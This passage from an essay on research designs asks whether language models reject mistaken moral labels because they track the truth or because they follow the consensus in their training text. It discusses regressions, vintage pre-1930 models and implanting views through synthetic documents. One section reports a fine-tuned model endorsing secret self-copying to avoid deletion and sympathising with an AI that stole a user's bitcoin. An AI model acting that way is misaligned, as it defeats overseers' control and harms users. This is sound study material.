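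A model might also condemn crates by extrapolating from history. Its training text records how moral concern spread to slaves, to women and, to some extent, to animals, so the verdict could be a forecast of what people will think next. Researchers could ask the base model to continue an article dated 2100 about changing attitudes, and compare its forecasts with its verdicts. If the two always match, extrapolation could still explain the verdicts. To separate them, researchers need items where the apparent trend leads away from the better-supported verdict. Compulsory sterilisation is a historical example, since many educated reformers in the early twentieth century regarded it as progress. Finding a present-day example that people would accept is much harder.

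The remaining explanation is that the model uses a popular principle to reject a popular verdict. Most people agree that severe suffering matters more than a small saving, and the model may have learned this from its training text and applied it to pigs. Models don't automatically apply principles to concrete cases. Yu and colleagues cite earlier evidence of "moral hypocrisy" in language models, where their verdicts on concrete cases don't match the abstract principles they endorse.

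Prompting can narrow such gaps. When Lee and colleagues had models state a relevant moral principle before answering, double refusals became less common and consistent pairs more common, although some models began to favour action in both versions of a case. Having models answer first and then argue against their answer made double refusals more common. So if a model labels the bacon purchase wrong only after stating a principle, stating the principle probably led to that verdict. Researchers could also train another copy of the model on cases like the puppy purchase, with each case labelled "not wrong". If its verdict on the bacon then changes too, the model was judging the pigs by analogy with the dogs.

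### Whether consistency counts as moral insight

This last explanation is less clearly a rival. Much of what we call moral progress consists of applying accepted principles to people who had been arbitrarily left out. Someone in the letter-opening society who extended their view of housemates' letters to wives' letters would have learned something about how to treat wives, and a model that did the same would seem to have learned it too. A model that condemned the crates because of the suffering they cause would also meet May's standard for moral competence, which requires basing verdicts on morally relevant considerations.

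Consistent reasoning extends bad principles to new cases as readily as good ones. If a society accepts husbands opening their wives' letters because it believes wives owe their husbands obedience, a consistent model could conclude that husbands may read their wives' diaries too.

A model that detects a conflict also has to resolve it. In the bacon case, it could keep the principle about suffering or the popular verdict on bacon. If it always keeps whichever has more support in its training text, it is still following the consensus, but on principles. It would keep its verdict on crates if most people disagreed with it, but not if most people had a different view of suffering. This meets the definition of truth-tracking for popular verdicts but not for popular principles, so it seems fair to call it a limited kind of moral insight.

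Researchers could test whether a model does more than follow majority opinion by using cases where a principle conflicts with a specific judgment and the more popular of the two is mistaken. Suppose 95% of writers in the letter-opening society hold that a husband may do as he likes with anything in his house, while 70% condemn a husband who burns his wife's letters from her sister. A model that sides with the stronger consensus would excuse the burning. If a model trained on labels that excuse the husband still condemned him and gave up the principle, neither popular opinion nor a general preference for principles would easily explain the result.

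## Measuring and changing the consensus itself

Planting popular errors changes the labels but not the consensus in the pretraining data. Researchers could instead keep the planted labels fixed and compare cases, or whole models, where the consensus differs. If prior-reversion is correct, a model's resistance to mistaken labels should weaken as the majority against them shrinks, and disappear when the majority supports them.

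### Comparing equally unpopular labels

The cheapest design needs no new models. Before fine-tuning, the researchers record how many people disagree with each label they are about to use. Afterwards they note which labels the model rejects and fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes:

$$\log\frac{P_i}{1-P_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_i + \beta_2 M_i.$$

Here $P_i$ is the chance that the model rejects label $i$, $D_i$ is the log-odds that a randomly chosen person disagrees with the label, and $M_i$ is 1 if the label is mistaken and 0 if correct. The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures the influence of majority opinion, and $\beta_2$ measures whether the model rejects mistaken labels more often than equally unpopular correct ones. $\beta_2$ should be zero under pure prior-reversion and positive under truth-tracking.

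In this invented example, $\beta_0$ is −1 and $\beta_1$ is 1. The table gives the chance that the model rejects a label.

| People who disagree with the label | Correct label | Mistaken label if $\beta_2 = 0$ | Mistaken label if $\beta_2 = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 77% | 94% |
| 60% | 36% | 36% | 71% |
| 10% | 4% | 4% | 15% |

In a dataset like ETHICS, nearly all planted errors fall in the top row and nearly all correct labels in the bottom row. Even if $\beta_2$ were zero, the model would reject 77% of the mistaken labels and only 4% of the correct ones, which would look like excellent moral judgment. The regression can correct for this only if the data also include correct labels that most people reject or mistaken labels that most people accept, so the researchers still have to argue that the majority is sometimes wrong. Mildly contested cases help a little, because a correct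 label that 45% of people reject is almost as unpopular as a mistaken one that 55% reject.

The researchers also need their cases to cover many topics. Forty cases about farm animals may all turn out the same way for the same reason, and they would then provide little more evidence than one case.

### Controlling for too much

The base model's own probabilities require no survey and probably predict its behaviour better than one would, but they can differ from majority opinion, which makes them an unreliable measure of $D$. Suppose a base model has worked out that it's wrong to buy bacon from a farm that keeps its pigs in tiny crates. It gives "wrong" a probability of 80%, although only 25% of people agree. After fine-tuning on "not wrong" labels, it still answers "wrong". Measuring $D$ with the model's probabilities would make majority opinion look like the explanation.

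If the researchers take $D$ from the model's probabilities, they get 1.39, which means strong disagreement with the label. The rejection then looks like what majority opinion would produce, and adds nothing to $\beta_2$. Statisticians call this over-control, which means adjusting for something through which the cause has its effect, in this case the knowledge the analysis was supposed to detect. If the researchers take $D$ from a survey instead, they get −1.10, and the same rejection counts as evidence for truth-tracking.

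Surveys can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the pretraining text condemns the crates more than the public does, a model that only follows that text will reject the label more often than the survey predicts, and the difference will appear in the regression as an effect of correctness. Where the text is available, counting the verdicts in it avoids both problems, though sarcasm and unstated opinions limit the count's accuracy.

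Researchers could fit the regression once with the survey and once with the model's own probabilities. If $\beta_2$ is near zero even with the survey, there is no sign of truth-tracking. If it is clearly positive even with the model's own probabilities, something besides the model's starting view helped it reject mistaken labels, though that could be correctly labelled cases in the same training set. The most likely result may be that $\beta_2$ is positive with the survey and near zero with the probabilities. This would be the least helpful result, because it would fit both a model that makes better moral judgments than the public and a model that repeats better judgments from its training text.

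Even if researchers could measure the consensus perfectly, it would still not be randomly assigned across acts. Acts that nearly everyone condemns also tend to be simple and often discussed, which might make them easier to judge. To rule out such explanations, researchers have to change the consensus themselves.

### Models from before a cut-off date

The most thorough way to change the consensus is to pretrain a model on text from a period when people thought differently. *Vintage Large Language Models*, the transcript of a talk, calls a model "vintage" if it is trained only on material from before a chosen date.

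Asking a modern model to answer as if it were 1900 is a poor substitute for using a model trained only on text from the period. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, compare such a modern model to a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 but can't forget that the Second World War followed. Underwood (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, reports that examples of old prose in the prompt didn't make a modern model write in period style. Output from a model fine-tuned on old prose fooled an automated judge but not human readers. These tests concerned style, which is easier to imitate than a moral outlook.

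Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch. The History LLMs project at the University of Zurich, which includes Göttlich and colleagues, produced Ranke-4B. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on similar models for Polish, gives Ranke-4B's size and training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model trained on books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which was trained almost entirely on books in Harvard's library. *GPT-1905* is smaller. The table counts training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

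| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| *GPT-1905* | 3.29 billion | About 40 billion tokens | Before 1905 |

For a current model, a label that calls buying a slave "not wrong" is an ordinary planted error, because recent text overwhelmingly condemns slavery. For a model trained mostly on text by people who accepted slavery, the same label is a popular error. Researchers could give both models the same labels. Prior-reversion predicts that only the current model will reject them, while truth-tracking predicts that both will.

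Hardly anyone today would dispute this design's answer key, which is an advantage. The test only needs the old majority to have been wrong about slavery, and someone who rejects that has to defend slavery or give up the idea that majorities can be wrong about morals. An essay in The Philosopher does question whether we can know that slavery was always wrong, since reflective people with the same basic emotions as ours once justified it, and moral opinion keeps changing in ways nobody foresees. That is a good reason for modesty about present-day views in general, but the test relies only on the view that slavery was wrong.

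None of the models in the table suits the slavery example. British campaigners were already attacking slavery in the late eighteenth century, and all four models were trained on text written long after abolition. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from 1800 to 1900. A suitable English model would probably have to be trained only on text from before about 1780, and much less text survives from then.

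Researchers could choose better topics by measuring when a consensus changed. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) uses word embeddings to infer how moral attitudes to slavery and democracy changed over centuries. Word embeddings represent words as points and place those with similar uses close together. The method could help find practices that people still accepted at a model's cut-off date and later came to condemn.

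### The moral verdicts of a model from 1930

Race and gender are more promising topics for the existing models. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) took twelve old survey questions on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty and married women taking paid work, and turned them into unfinished sentences. They sampled verdicts repeatedly from talkie and GPT-5.5, and the two models usually gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve. For example, talkie called interracial marriage "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects, so the models' verdicts would presumably match more often on everyday acts.

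It is less clear that talkie's verdicts match what people thought in 1930. Eight of the sentences came from early Gallup polls, and talkie sided with the oldest recorded majority on five of them. Random guessing would match at least five 36% of the time. Gallup's polls began in 1935, after the model's text was written, so some mismatches may reflect real changes in opinion. Researchers should count opinions in text from the period before using one of talkie's verdicts as an example of a popular error.

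In the main experiment, 121 people questioned talkie to see whether this changed their view of the past. Participants often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but not in its judgments about particular groups. A planted-error test could use this kind of conflict between a popular principle and a popular verdict. If researchers labelled marriages between people of different races "wrong" and talkie still came to accept them, it might have applied the principle of equality more consistently than most of the writers it learned from.

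### Dissenters and later text

A model trained only on old texts could also reject an error that was popular at the time because it repeats what dissenters wrote. Abolitionists published many pamphlets and sermons, so text from a slave-owning society might condemn slavery more often than its people did. To check for this, researchers would have to count the dissenting passages and, ideally, train a second model without them.

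A cut-off date doesn't limit a model's training text to one period's views, either. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie, when asked who the current American president is, sometimes answers Herbert Hoover and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. Its training text mixes views from many decades, so the consensus in that text may not match the majority view in any of them.

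Text from after the cut-off is harder to deal with. An early version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Their filter used the date a series started, so it let in volumes published long after 1913. In a test about racial segregation, training on text about the Act would come close to leaking the answer. Some information about the New Deal and the United Nations likewise ended up in talkie.

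Luo and colleagues measured this leakage with 1,744 historical events. One chat version of TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of 0.6% of the events after its cut-off and 20.3% of the earlier ones. Because it missed most of the earlier events too, it may have learned from more late text than the 0.6% figure suggests. They add that leaked social values are harder to detect than leaked facts. A passage can express a later attitude without mentioning anything that happened after 1913.

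Some influence from the present is unavoidable even if every document is dated correctly. *Vintage Large Language Models* points out that the material that survives depends on what later people cared about. Libraries, for example, may have kept and scanned abolitionist pamphlets partly because abolition won.

Training a vintage model as an assistant can also give it modern values. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers during assistant training, and acknowledge that these ratings made the model less true to its period. Researchers should therefore introduce the mistaken labels in the base version. They should also write the cases in period prose. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in an older style, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

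### A matched pair

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on recent web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Researchers could give both models examples that label interracial marriages "wrong", along with ordinary errors, such as labelling theft "not wrong". If both models resist the errors about theft but only the twin resists those about marriage, the difference in their training text is the obvious explanation.

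The ordinary errors are especially important here because talkie is the weaker model. It does worse than its twin even on questions that someone from 1930 could have answered, so labels of any kind may override its answers more easily.

A longer series of cut-off dates would give better evidence than one pair. Ranke-4B already has several, and *ProgressGym* (Yang, 2024) presents 18 historical models that draw on nine centuries of text. Under prior-reversion, the first models to reject a mistaken label should have cut-offs near the date when the majority in their text began to reject it. If models with earlier cut-offs also reject the label, they may be tracking the truth, repeating dissenters or extrapolating a trend. One of *ProgressGym*'s tasks is to predict moral progress, so researchers could check how well the same models extrapolate.

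If today's vintage models accepted the mistaken labels, that would be weak evidence about how the best current models would behave. One vintage model, talkie, can write only the simplest computer programs, even after seeing examples, so it may also be unable to follow a moral principle to an unpopular conclusion. Rejection of the labels would be more informative, provided that dissent and leakage couldn't explain it.

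### Implanting and editing moral views

Researchers can also try to change the consensus in a finished model. Slocum and colleagues did this for false facts by training models on invented documents. In a later informal experiment, a researcher used the same method on a moral claim, fine-tuning the assistant model Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents reporting that in 2027 a prestigious consortium had found advanced language models to be moral persons. Afterwards, the model scored highly on several of Slocum and colleagues' belief tests.

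The claim affected some of the fine-tuned model's other moral judgments. One set of questions concerned an AI that had taken its user's bitcoin because it was doing degrading work without pay. The fine-tuned model sympathised with the AI in 38% of its answers, compared with almost none before fine-tuning. Putting the claim in the prompt had an even larger effect. In simulated interviews about AI welfare, the fine-tuned model called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying itself to avoid deletion. But in five workplace scenarios with similar conflicts, it behaved much as it had before fine-tuning.

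The pattern is tentative because each scenario had only four or five conversations. The implanted claim seemed to have the most effect when a question contained a cue, such as the year 2027. The documents also described a finding by experts, not a view that most people held. A model could believe that the experts had said this without changing its own moral outlook much.

Ripa and Davies tested whether their edits to GPT-2 XL, such as the one that makes cheating on an exam a sign of "creativity", still hold after rewording. They reworded either the act ("bending the rules during an exam") or the verb that links it to the judgment. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are averages over 1,200 edits.

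| Method | Original wording | Reworded act | Reworded verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (trains a small add-on to the model) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| IKE (puts examples in the prompt) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| SERAC (sends relevant questions to a separate model) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ROME (rewrites part of one layer) | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

ROME worked almost every time on the original sentence but usually failed when the act was described differently. A researcher who checked only the original wording would think the model had a new view of cheating, when it had mostly learned a new ending for one sentence. None of the methods had much effect on neighbouring judgments, although Ripa and Davies consider their test of this limited. That is a success for a precise edit, but these edits don't imitate a real consensus about cheating well, because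 a real one would affect many related judgments.

Real books are another option. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) fine-tuned models on books from single decades. On one prompt about women's fiancés, references to same-sex relationships rose from 2% in the 1950s model to 12% in the 2010s model. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, but the model keeps what it learned from modern text.

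### Installing a false consensus

Researchers could use these methods to take a verdict that nearly everyone accepts, such as that it's wrong to read a partner's messages, and make it unpopular in a model's training text. Starting with such a verdict would avoid the dispute about the answer key.

1. Write thousands of advice columns, forum threads and stories in which people treat snooping as harmless. Continue pretraining one copy of a base model on them, and another copy on matching documents that condemn snooping.
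2. Check that the copy with the approving documents now leans towards "not wrong" on new cases and in several wordings.
3. Fine-tune both copies on the same eight snooping cases, all labelled "not wrong".
4. Test both on further snooping cases.

If only the copy with the condemning documents resists the labels, that is direct evidence that consensus can cause resistance, because the copies are otherwise the same. Comparisons between existing cases cannot provide such evidence.

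The result is harder to interpret if the copy trained on the approving documents also answers "wrong". The model may have reasoned that snooping betrays the partner's trust. But it could also be repeating an older consensus against snooping from its original pretraining text, if the new documents changed that view only superficially. The blatant falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted in models were fragile in this way.

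Researchers can measure the depth of an implanted view by counting the labels needed to reverse it. In the earlier toy model, ten labels reversed a verdict that started at 95%. If five labels reverse an implanted verdict that also starts at 95%, the implanted view is shallower, though the starting probabilities don't show it.

Researchers could also use a practice that the original text never mentions, such as recording a sleeping partner's dreams, so that the model has no older verdict to return to. The model could still reject the false consensus by applying the widely held principle of privacy, but it would have to disagree with everyone in its text about dream recorders. The cleanest solution is to change the text during pretraining. *Vintage Large Language Models* suggests training a model on text up to a certain date and then splitting it into two branches that continue on different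 data. For one branch, researchers could rewrite every passage that condemns snooping, but they would have to find them all, including those that only imply the condemnation.

### Cost, realism and what each design can exclude

| Design | Cost | Realism | What a clear result could exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression across cases | A survey and ordinary fine-tuning | High, because the model and its consensus are real | That the measured strength of the consensus fully explains which labels a model rejects |
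| Models trained on old text | Very high to train, low to reuse | High, but the models are weak and their text mixes decades | That rejecting a past error depends on modern text, if little has leaked |
| Implanted consensus | Low | Doubtful, because the original view may survive underneath | That the consensus makes no difference to resistance |

Training a frontier model could cost more than $200 million, according to *Vintage Large Language Models*, and even *GPT-1905* used 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips. talkie's training used about 11,000 times as many tokens as the experiment on moral personhood. But researchers can download talkie, and Yakura and colleagues note that its release includes the modern twin. A planted-error test on the pair would therefore now cost little more than ordinary fine-tuning, though no one appears to have published one.
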